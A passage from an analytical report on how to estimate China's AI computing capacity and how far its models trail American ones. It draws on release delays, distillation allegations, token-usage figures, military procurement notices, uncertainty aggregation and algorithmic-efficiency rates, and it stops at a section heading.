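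The US government has delayed releases too. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. If such measures keep the strongest American models off the market, comparing the models on sale will make Chinese labs look closer to American ones than they are.

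scaling01 suspected that this explained much of K3's apparent success, because the American labs probably had stronger models finished but not released. There is some support for this in the August scores. Within weeks of K3's release, Anthropic had brought out Opus 5, which beat K3 on the Artificial Analysis index by 3 points, so it must have been nearly ready in July. The other models on which scaling01's argument relies were only presumed to be finished.

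Chinese labs also hold models back. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the cyber risk, although a late release can have other causes, such as a shortage of chips. Delays make testing harder too. UK AISI and CAISI examined K3 before Moonshot published its parameters, and could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

An analyst who tried to correct the lag by using the date when each lab finished its model would exaggerate it if only American labs disclose those dates. The correction would move American models earlier and leave Chinese models at their release dates.

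### Distillation

A test measures what a model can do, but not how its maker achieved it. If a lab made its model by distilling a stronger American one, the score accurately measures the model's ability but overstates what the lab could have built alone. An analyst who used the score to estimate the lab's research skill or training compute would guess too high.

A lab can distill a stronger model without access to its parameters by querying it through ordinary accounts and training its own model on the answers. scaling01 also counts it as distillation when a lab asks the stronger model to judge answers from the lab's own model and trains on those judgments.

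The most direct evidence of distillation comes from Anthropic. Axios reports that the company has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, in which they allegedly trained on millions of exchanges with American models. Anthropic can see who uses its service and what they ask, so it is well placed to detect such a campaign. But it also competes with these labs, and outsiders can't inspect its records. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. They would have reason to deny it even if it were true, so their denials are weak evidence too.

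The alleged scale gives a rough idea of what distillation could contribute. Suppose a lab collected 10 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each (both figures are only illustrative). That would be 20 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. So little text can't replace pre-training, which takes nearly all the computing time, but it could be very valuable in post-training. Distillation on this scale would save a lab some research and expensive data, but the lab would still need chips.

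scaling01 looked for indirect evidence in the pace of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese labs have gained points on the Artificial Analysis index faster than American ones, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could several other things. Catching up is easier than leading, labs can prepare for the skills that the index tests, and scaling01 looked only at the two fastest-improving Chinese labs. scaling01 doesn't consider it a particularly good estimate of when large-scale distillation began.

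The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cyber attacks. If American models refuse to write attack code for ordinary users, a lab that trained on their answers would see few examples of it. But a lab that had never distilled anything could show the same weakness if it had put little effort into cyber training.

Outsiders may get better evidence as distillation gets harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, that American labs now hide more of their models' reasoning, and that DeepSeek is reportedly already having trouble as a result. If Chinese labs had relied heavily on distillation, their progress should slow. But the US also restricted their access to rented chips in November, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which change caused any slowdown.

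## Services in use and government purchasing

Once a model is on sale, the amount people use it gives a clue to how many chips its developer is running. Every answer takes computing time, so:

chips running = users × tokens per user per hour ÷ tokens served per chip-hour

ChinaTalk assumes that 300 million people in China use AI casually, at about 1,000 tokens a day each. For business customers, it assumes that one H100e serves 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that speed, the casual users would need about 15,600 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that they need about 1,000, which implies a speed of 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e. The sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the assumed speed, because both calculations use the same number of users and tokens per user.

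### From workloads to a national total

In April 2026 ChinaTalk applied this approach to all of China's AI use, including chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance. It estimated that these services need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are not always in use, because demand drops overnight and operators keep spare capacity for surges, so ChinaTalk divided this figure by 55%, its middle guess at their average utilization.

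It estimated training separately, at 298 million H100e-hours a year. That is about 71 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3, which ChinaTalk had set at one and a half times the reported GPU-hours. If a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so the country needs about 128,000 chips.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Inference, running continuously | 237,000 |
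| Divided by 55% | 431,000 |
| Plus the training pool | 558,000 |
| Divided by 20% fleet utilization | 2.8 million |

Fleet utilization is the share of all chips owned that are working at a given moment. ChinaTalk chose 20% to allow for chips that are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. The estimated total almost equals ChinaTalk's separate count of chips, but it depends heavily on that guess. The total is 5.6 million chips at 10% utilization and 1.9 million at 30%. ChinaTalk's figure of about 186,000 chips per percentage point is an average over that range. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by more than 500,000, while going from 29% to 30% lowers it by only 64,000.

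### Idle chips counted twice

ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips doing any work, but applies it to a total of 558,000 chips that already includes many idle ones. Dividing by 55% added idle inference chips to that total, and the training pool includes chips that sit idle for eight months a year between runs. Spread over a full year, the training hours would keep about 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives about 271,000 working at an average moment.

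| Fleet utilization | 558,000 divided by the rate | 271,000 divided by the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Part of the 55% adjustment covers chips that are waiting for memory in the middle of a job, and these count as working. The right starting number is therefore between 271,000 and 558,000. Dividing by 20% gives a total between 1.4 and 2.8 million.

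A single rate also hides differences between uses. Recommendation systems run day and night with little drop in demand, while training clusters stop between runs. Some companies switch chips between inference and training. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, when DeepSeek served users from 227 servers on average and 278 at the peak. At night it moved servers to research and training. An estimate that adds separate allowances for idle inference chips and idle training chips would overstate how much hardware such a company needs.

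There is some evidence for a low rate. In March 2025, ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* described overcapacity, because many companies had stopped training new models and users did not yet need all the chips this freed. It also forecast that the surplus would end in mid-2025, so 20% may have been more accurate for early 2025 than for April 2026. A better method would estimate how many chips the work needs, then add recently delivered chips that are not yet running.

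The fixed rate has an even larger effect on ChinaTalk's forecasts. ChinaTalk calculates that China will need 11 million H100e by the end of 2026 if inference grows fivefold. But the same growth raises the minimum installed base to only about 2.3 million, which a fleet of 2.8 million could cover by using idle chips.

### Token counts from ByteDance and the government

Some newer disclosures report usage directly. ByteDance's Doubao models processed 12.7 trillion tokens a day in March 2025 and more than 30 trillion that September, according to KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025). TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) reports that the figure passed 120 trillion in March 2026, and TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) puts it at 180 trillion in June. The figures come from the president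 of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, who has a commercial interest in reporting high usage.

China's National Data Administration put national use at 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, CGTN reports. ByteDance alone would account for 86% of that. Yet IDC estimated that ByteDance's Volcano Engine processed only 49.2% of the tokens in China's cloud market in the first half of 2025, ahead of Alibaba and Baidu. ByteDance may have gained share since then, but the three figures probably also cover different things. For example, ByteDance's total may include its own apps and users abroad, which a count of cloud customers' use would leave out.

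A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that processing the official count of 140 trillion tokens a day, at the assumed speed of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, would take 7.3 million H100e. That is 31 times ChinaTalk's figure for all inference. Dividing the 7.3 million by 55% and then by 20% would imply that China has more than 60 million H100e, three times the world's stock of high-end AI compute as ChinaTalk reports it. The assumed speed must be far too low for most of this traffic, unless the official count is badly wrong.

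Measured speeds vary widely. DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025 come to 776 billion tokens on an average of 1,814 H800s, or 17.8 million per chip-hour. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) independently supports this, reporting H100 speeds equivalent to about 18 million at DeepSeek's mix of input and output tokens. But SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* found only 74 tokens per second per chip (about 0.27 million per hour) when each user received 50 tokens per second, and at most 1,376 (about 5 million per hour).

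| Source of the speed | Million tokens per chip-hour | H100e needed for 140 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, fast service for each user | 0.27 | 22 million |
| ChinaTalk's assumption | 0.8 | 7.3 million |
| SemiAnalysis, highest measured | 5.0 | 1.2 million |
| DeepSeek's own service | 17.8 | 330,000 |

Much of the variation comes from how many requests a chip handles together. Fetching the model's parameters once for a large batch raises total output but makes each user wait longer. Repeated text also contributes, because it takes little new computing. Of DeepSeek's 608 billion input tokens that day, 342 billion matched text it had already processed and stored. Excluding those matches, DeepSeek handled 10 million tokens per chip-hour. AI agents, which TechNode names as one cause of Doubao's growth, often resend the same long context, so their token counts can rise much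 faster than their need for chips.

At DeepSeek's speed, serving the official total would take 330,000 H100e, which is not far from ChinaTalk's 237,000. This only weakly supports ChinaTalk's figure, because its inputs were very different. About 75,000 of the 237,000 are for recommendation, surveillance, military and industrial systems. At 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, the remaining 162,000 could serve only about 3 trillion tokens a day. ChinaTalk seems to have greatly underestimated both usage and chip speed, and the two errors largely cancel.

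### Business use, recommendation and surveillance

ChinaTalk's two divisions turn each H100e running continuously into about nine in the national total, so small mistakes about individual workloads grow.

Business use is the largest inference category, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk started from OpenAI's report that about 200 organizations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums imply about 41,000 H100e for OpenAI's customers. ChinaTalk added rough guesses for other American providers and set Chinese use at 40% of the American total, because Chinese companies build AI less deeply into their software. Across ChinaTalk's range of 20,000 to 70,000 H100e for business use, the national total varies between 2.5 and 3 million.

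TechNode's report allows a partial check. By March 2026, 140 companies had each used more than 1 trillion tokens on Volcano Engine, up from 100 at the end of 2025. The new figure is 70% of OpenAI's. The comparison is loose because ByteDance counts all use to date and OpenAI counts one year, but Doubao's traffic had grown so fast that most of the total was probably recent. The 40% may well be too low. Customer numbers alone are less useful, because one of the 300,000 business customers Alibaba reported in 2024 could use more computing than thousands of others.

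ChinaTalk's estimate included 30,000 H100 equivalents for the recommendation systems behind shopping and video apps. Many of these systems run on specialized chips, so converting their work into H100 equivalents may overstate the demand for advanced AI chips.

ChinaTalk is least confident about the 45,000 H100e it allowed for surveillance, military and industrial uses combined. It estimates that China has 600 to 700 million cameras. A small chip in the camera can spot a face, but matching that face across many cameras may need a data centre. Military use leaves "essentially no public trace" for this kind of estimate to draw on. If the true figure for the whole category were twice as high, the national total would rise by about 410,000.

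### Slow service, prices and late releases

A provider that is short of chips can raise its prices, limit how much each customer uses, or let customers wait longer. Outsiders can see all three, but each can have other causes. A provider may limit usage to stop competitors from collecting its model's answers, or raise prices just to make a profit.

DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second in February 2025. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* mentions a Beijing start-up that later chose a competitor because DeepSeek's model was "too slow". The slow speed is consistent with a chip shortage, but DeepSeek may also have preferred to offer cheap service and keep chips for research. At $2 per chip-hour, its computing cost at the time was about 11 cents per million tokens, while SemiAnalysis calculates $4.38 for fast service on H100s. Low token prices are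 poor evidence that chips are plentiful, because they can result from slow service or from selling below cost to win customers.

Delayed releases are just as ambiguous. DeepSeek's R2 model was due in May 2025 but had not appeared by August. According to eWeek, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had failed to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had urged it to use, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) presented this as a sign of the limits of Chinese processors. The problem was the quality of the chips and their software, so the delay is weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek's founder had also reportedly insisted on taking longer to make a better model, and the company had no outside investors to hurry him.

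In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited Reuters for the claim that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026), is more careful. It says that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, and that one source blamed the delay partly on American labs' better defences against distillation. The same source said that the new US limits on rented computing could delay the launch further, into 2027.

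The dates support that reading. The rule had taken effect only a week earlier and gave existing data-centre operators 90 days to get licences. Some landlords may have turned Chinese customers away sooner, so a shortage could still have contributed. Zhipu did release GLM-5.4 that week. It was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while GLM-5.5 was planned to have roughly 3 trillion. A lab short of chips might release a smaller model, but so might one that had found a more efficient design, as Zhipu says it had.

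Moonshot's situation is better evidence of scarcity. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not replace its overseas computing, and that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. Another source confirmed that the company was looking for chips in Europe and said it also planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their chips. These are anonymous forecasts, but the search for alternatives would take Moonshot time and money. The search is also hard to reconcile with a national fleet that is 80% idle, unless the idle chips are unsuitable for training or their owners won't rent them out. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports spare capacity elsewhere in Asia after the US tightened its rules, so chips can be idle in one place while labs run short in another.

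### What military purchasing notices show

The Chinese military publishes some of its AI purchases, which gives outsiders a little evidence about the category that usage data miss. The largest published studies count different kinds of document:

| Study | Documents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, September 2025 | 2,857 AI-related contract awards | 2023–2024 |
| CSET, February 2026 | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–2024 |
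| WireScreen, June 2026 | More than 3,800 military and government computing purchases, over 540 of which name a chip model | 2019–2025 |

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study of contract awards, found 1,560 winning organizations. It focused on the 338 that won at least two contracts. Almost three quarters of those were companies that reported no state ownership, though state firms and defence-linked institutes still dominated the top of the list. Awards rose 20%, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16%.

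The 2,090 awards that stated a value totaled only $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. If the military had spent all of it on chips at the Supermicro case's price of $17,700 per H100e, it would have bought about 30,000 H100e, or 1% of ChinaTalk's national total. But the contracts also covered software, drones, robots and much else. The study left out classified purchases, so this figure is not an upper limit on military computing.

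Requests reveal more about what the military wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes requests for tools to find ships and submarines, produce and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers say they can't tell whether any request led to a working system. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the paper's 9,000 requests wouldn't give a success rate, because one purchase can produce several notices and some awards may never appear in public.

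Other studies looked for particular models and chips. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of military purchasing documents naming DeepSeek over six months in 2025, on a website that posts about 25,000 notices a day. It also found that police uses were mostly pilots and that officers mainly used DeepSeek to draft documents. According to Taipei Times (2025), Reuters separately checked military tenders and patents and found demand for Huawei chips, but could not verify every tender that Jamestown had seen.

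WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counted 177 records that name Nvidia's A100, 70 for the A800, 58 for the H100 and 17 for the H800. A single record can cover one chip or a whole cluster. Some of the tenders failed, so a record does not prove that the military obtained the chips. The largest contract was for 474 servers at about $55 million, or $116,000 each. That is less than half the $268,000 average for the shipments that C4ADS found, so the servers may have held fewer or older chips than a standard eight-chip machine.

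*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a May 2025 request from a military laboratory for 16 H100s, enough to fill two servers, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests for American AI hardware from 2023 to 2026 but say their data can't show how much of this hardware the military uses. Some requests were for computing time instead of chips, which a count of hardware purchases would miss.

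A military request, like the tenders for cloud computing, shows demand, and an award also identifies the supplier and usually the price. Neither shows that the equipment arrived, worked or went into service, and outsiders rarely find the delivery and test records that would show this.

### Fewer notices within reach

Even these documents are becoming harder to use. Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are "no longer accessible online", and they don't cite individual notices, so other researchers can't look up the originals, though they can contact the team with questions.

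The problem extends well beyond military notices. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were unreachable from abroad. About 10% explicitly blocked foreign visitors, and he attributes most of the other failures to poor network links. Foreign users also lost access to several privately run sources in 2022 and 2023, including the company database Qichacha, which makes it harder to identify a supplier's owners.

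Brussee links the explicit blocking to officials' worries that foreigners can piece together sensitive information from harmless-looking documents. He also found that the blocking varied greatly between local governments, so the notices that remain visible may not be typical of the country. If foreign researchers count fewer AI purchases next year, the military may have bought less, or the researchers may have lost access to its notices.

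## Combining sparse evidence, and how past estimates fared

No single source reveals China's total computing capacity, so analysts estimate its parts separately and add them up. In April 2026, ChinaTalk reached a total of 2.8 million H100e this way:

| Source of chips | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
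| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

### Adding uncertain numbers

A Monte Carlo simulation can do this addition. In each round, it draws one random value for each source, picking more likely values more often, and adds the four values. One round might draw 450,000 H100e of legal imports, 900,000 smuggled, 800,000 Chinese-made and 700,000 rented, for a total of 2.85 million. After many thousands of rounds, the analyst sorts the totals. The middle one is the median, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

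ChinaTalk ran simulations for smuggled and rented chips, but it seems to have calculated its interval for the national total by adding the ends of four component intervals. The lower ends add up to 1.75 million and the upper ends to 4.8 million. It seems to have combined its smuggling estimates for 2024 and 2025 in the same way, because the ends of the two-year interval are exactly the sums of the yearly ends.

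Adding the ends assumes that all four estimates are too high together or too low together. If their errors were unrelated, a high value for one source would often meet a low value for another, and the interval would shrink to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. (This uses a standard shortcut: square each source's distance from its middle estimate to the end of its interval, add the squares and take the square root.)

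For example, suppose four sources each supply either 100,000 or 200,000 chips, with equal chances. If the sources are independent, the total has a 1 in 16 chance of being 400,000, the same chance of being 800,000, and a 7 in 8 chance of falling between 500,000 and 700,000. But if a single cause pushes all four the same way, the total is always 400,000 or 800,000. An analyst who treated the sources as independent would then put most of the probability on totals that can't occur.

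The errors in ChinaTalk's count are partly shared, because smuggled and rented chips both include many Blackwells and a wrong conversion to H100e would affect both. Other errors cancel in the total. If the chips that Megaspeed could not account for are in a Malaysian data centre serving Chinese customers, counting them as smuggled instead of rented leaves the total unchanged. The best interval is therefore probably between the two calculations.

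ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is right "within an order of magnitude", which is a wider range than its interval and, taken literally, would allow anything from 280,000 to 28 million. The count also includes chips that have broken down, which inflates it slightly. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that about 5% of A100s fail each year in heavy use. At that rate, China would lose about 90,000 H100e a year from the 1.8 million inside the country, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

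Epoch AI accounted for shared errors in its study of smuggling. It split 2025 into three periods because the H20 ban changed the market partway through the year. Sampling each period independently would have made the estimate for 2025 look more certain than the one for 2024 just because it had more parts. Epoch therefore added a random shock that raises or lowers the estimates for all three periods together, typically by a factor of up to about 1.65. It sized the shock to give both years the same relative uncertainty.

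### Averaging two estimates of one quantity

Epoch AI averaged its diversion and resale estimates, whose medians were 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. The combined median was 660,000, close to the higher of the two.

Suppose two analysts each think 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 chips are equally likely, so both have a median of 200,000. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results: 100,000, 150,000 (twice), 200,000, 250,000 (twice), 300,000 (twice) and 400,000. The median is now 250,000, although neither analyst has learned anything. The chances of the lowest and highest values have also each fallen from one in three to one in nine.

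Alternatively, analysts can pick one of the two estimates at random for each draw. In the example, this keeps the median at 200,000 and leaves the extremes as likely as before. With Epoch's two estimates weighted equally, it would give a median of about 600,000 H100e and a 90% interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million, compared with the published interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Averaging the two estimates makes sense when both methods are sound and their errors partly cancel, but picking between them at random makes more sense when one method may be badly wrong. The diversion estimate depends on a guessed detection rate and the resale estimate on a guessed volume per seller, so the wider interval from picking at random seems safer.

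### Two totals that agree

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, which started from AI use, also came to 2.8 million H100e. Its two writers worked separately and compared numbers only after both had finished, so neither could have adjusted their total to match the other's.

The agreement is still weak evidence, because almost any plausible utilization rate would have produced it. The demand-side method divides 558,000 H100e by a guessed fleet utilization, and any rate from 12% to 31% would have put the result inside the supply-side interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk considered 10% to 30% plausible, a range across which the total changes threefold. If the method had started from the 271,000 H100e busy at an average moment, the total would have been only 1.4 million, below the supply-side interval.

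ChinaTalk says both totals could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. The official Chinese figure of about 1.6 million H100e is a better check on ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million inside China, because officials gathered their own data.

ChinaTalk used the demand-side method to forecast that China would need about 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 if inference doubled, 11 million if it grew fivefold and 22 million if it grew tenfold. Later estimates for 2026 are near the bottom of that range. The Institute for Progress projected 4.6 million, and ChinaTalk's own figures from November imply about 6 million. But use grew much faster than the doubling in the lowest forecast. ByteDance's daily token count alone rose sixfold between September 2025 and June 2026. ChinaTalk had assumed that the number of chips would grow in step with use, but it apparently didn't.

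### From compute to capability

A count of chips doesn't say how good a lab's models will be. Analysts make that step by estimating how quickly better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability. If a lab has less compute than its rival, and its own compute stays fixed, then:

months to match the rival's present model = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

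ChinaTalk calculates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Suppose a Chinese lab has the same fraction of an American rival's training compute. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the lab needs about 14 months (12 × log 8 ÷ log 6) to match what the rival can build today, and the rival will have advanced further in that time.

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To isolate the effect of compute on a model's score, the paper uses three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same methods and data. On average, doubling the training compute raised the score by about 0.12. The leading models' scores rose by about 0.30 a year more than their extra compute could explain, and gaining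 0.30 through compute alone would take about six times as much compute.

That rate is very uncertain because it depends on few models. The three Llama families give yearly gains of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The lab would catch up in six months at the top of that range and never at the bottom.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, measured something closer to a follower's situation in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, its researcher fitted a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that level. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. MIRI contrasts these rates with an older estimate of threefold a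 year, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Months to match, with fixed compute | Months to match, if compute also grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate cited by MIRI | 23 | 10 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 14 | 8 |
| 16 | MIRI's median | 9 | 6 |

The last column matters because labs rarely keep their training compute fixed. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that the leading labs' training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year. A lab that kept pace, staying at an eighth of its rival's compute, would match the rival's present model much sooner than a lab whose compute didn't grow. Export controls aim to stop Chinese labs from keeping pace, so an analyst has to decide which column applies.

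Critics doubt the faster rates. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result by setting a very high starting point. The researcher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remain. Newer models may score well because their makers prepared for the benchmarks, and many use more computing time on each answer, which training compute doesn't include. The individual trend lines also vary widely, with yearly gains from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The researcher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. For the lab in the example, that interval means anything from three years to five months.

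All of these calculations assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that suggest the savings grow with scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for modern runs, which are many millions of times larger, a lab with less compute gains less from each advance, and the formula understates how hard it is to catch up.

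Labs can also catch up much faster than the formula allows. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. R1 came out four months after o1, according to *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group. Closing a tenfold gap in four months would imply an implausible thousandfold efficiency gain each year. The guess for o1 may be too high, and R1 matched o1 only on some benchmarks. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that this kind of training worked, and a steady yearly rate can't represent the effect of one such discovery.

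Epoch AI points out that efficiency gains close a gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. New methods spread in both directions, especially when Chinese labs publish theirs. But distillation favours the follower, and Epoch guesses that it could shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, but not close it. If distillation had the same effect as tripling the lab's compute, the lab in the example would face a gap of only 2.7 times and could match its rival's model in under seven months at the sixfold rate. Making the same adjustment with MIRI's rate would count distillation twice, because the models MIRI used include distilled ones.

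### What one lab can gather

The eightfold gap compares China with the whole world, and the gap between two labs can be very different. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so at least one of those two spent less than a twentieth as much as Anthropic. At the sixfold rate, a lab with fixed compute would take 20 months to close a twentyfold gap. ByteDance is much better placed, since it probably rents most of a very large campus in Johor.

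A lab can't put all of its compute into one run. Epoch reports that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that labs still need to do research even when they copy published methods. Harithas thought China could gather 100,000 chips for a single run. Even if all of them were H100s, they would be less than 4% of ChinaTalk's national total.

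The type of chip also limits the size of a training run. ChinaTalk expects Chinese labs to train on their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, and to use the rest mainly for serving users. Many smuggled chips may also be hard to combine into large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them and, according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. National chip totals are therefore more useful for estimating how many users China's AI services can handle than for predicting its next leading model.

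### An efficient lab or hidden chips

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, outsiders had two main explanations for its success. DeepSeek might have found much more efficient methods, or it might have had far more chips than it admitted. Analysts can compare such explanations by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be under each. Evidence that is equally likely under both doesn't help them choose.

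| Evidence | If DeepSeek was efficient | If DeepSeek had many hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks | Expected | Expected |
| DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for V3 | Expected | Expected, since it would hide the others |
| An outside company offered R1 at a similar price | Expected | Less likely |
| DeepSeek's service failed when users rushed in | Expected | Less likely |

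Goujon and colleagues provide the evidence in the last two rows. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Nebius, a cloud company outside China, offered R1 for $2.40. Nebius had no access to secret DeepSeek hardware, so the low price probably reflects a model that is cheap to run. Between late December 2024 and late February 2025, DeepSeek's service for developers ran at full performance only 93.66% of the time, falling short for nearly four days in total. A company with tens of thousands of spare chips could have added capacity.

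Suppose an analyst starts at even odds, and judges the similar price to be three times as likely, and the outages twice as likely, if DeepSeek was efficient than if it was not. The odds in favour of efficiency then become 3 × 2, or six to one, a probability of 86%. Both multipliers are illustrative and can be challenged. Nebius's price is evidence about the cost of running R1, but only weak evidence about the cost of training it. DeepSeek might also have let its service fail to keep chips for research. If the outages were equally likely either way, the odds would fall to three to one.

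The two explanations can also both be partly true. CSIS concludes that DeepSeek made real technical breakthroughs and benefited from failures in the early export controls. The evidence supports fairly well that DeepSeek used efficient methods, but it doesn't rule out that the company had many more chips than the 2,048 used for V3. Purchase records or electricity bills would better distinguish between the explanations, but DePue's fingerprint test would not, since it gives the same result for an H800 as for an H100.

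### Forecasts about Chinese models

R1 also upset expectations in Washington. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department published a plan to control access to AI chips worldwide, based on the assumption that the US could preserve its lead by keeping most computing in trusted hands. DeepSeek released R1 a week later. Goujon and colleagues describe US policy as swinging "from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt". They thought both reactions went too far, because efficient methods make computing power more valuable rather than replacing it.

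US officials made a forecast that is easier to check. Goujon and colleagues report that BIS expected Chinese labs to fall behind as Blackwell chips became the dominant AI hardware outside China by 2026. Published estimates of the labs' lag show no clear sign of this. But the forecast assumed that Chinese labs would be stuck with older chips, and DePue's results suggest that several of them got Blackwells. BIS may have overestimated how well the export controls would be enforced but still been right that the chips matter.

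In February 2025, Goujon and colleagues predicted that the US would probably extend its ban to weaker chips such as the H20. The US did so two months later but reversed the decision in July.

Simple trends have done reasonably well for AI as a whole. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the leading models of the following year. They attribute the error to reasoning models, which arrived just after the cut-off. A trend line can't predict a new kind of training, and the shift to reasoning models also helped DeepSeek surprise people.

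The next surprise was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, including CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Axios concluded that this lead might have collapsed. But CAISI had tested only one company's model, so its estimate couldn't show how well another Chinese lab might do three months later.

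Whether the older estimates held up depends on which lag is measured. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, K3 matched American models that were about five months old, a slightly shorter lag than the older estimates implied. But scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would need 11 months to match the best American model on sale when K3 came out, which is well within the old range. In April, Epoch AI predicted that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. Its later estimate of a six- to seven-month lag for GLM-5.3 fits that prediction so far.

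Some forecasts become impossible to check because the benchmark changes. In the exchange about MIRI's estimate, the critic predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model could score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index with about a thirteenth of the training compute that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had needed a year earlier. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, and a score of 65 is now much harder to reach. DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 in 2025, while one of the best American models scored only 65 in November 2026.

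### The smuggling forecast

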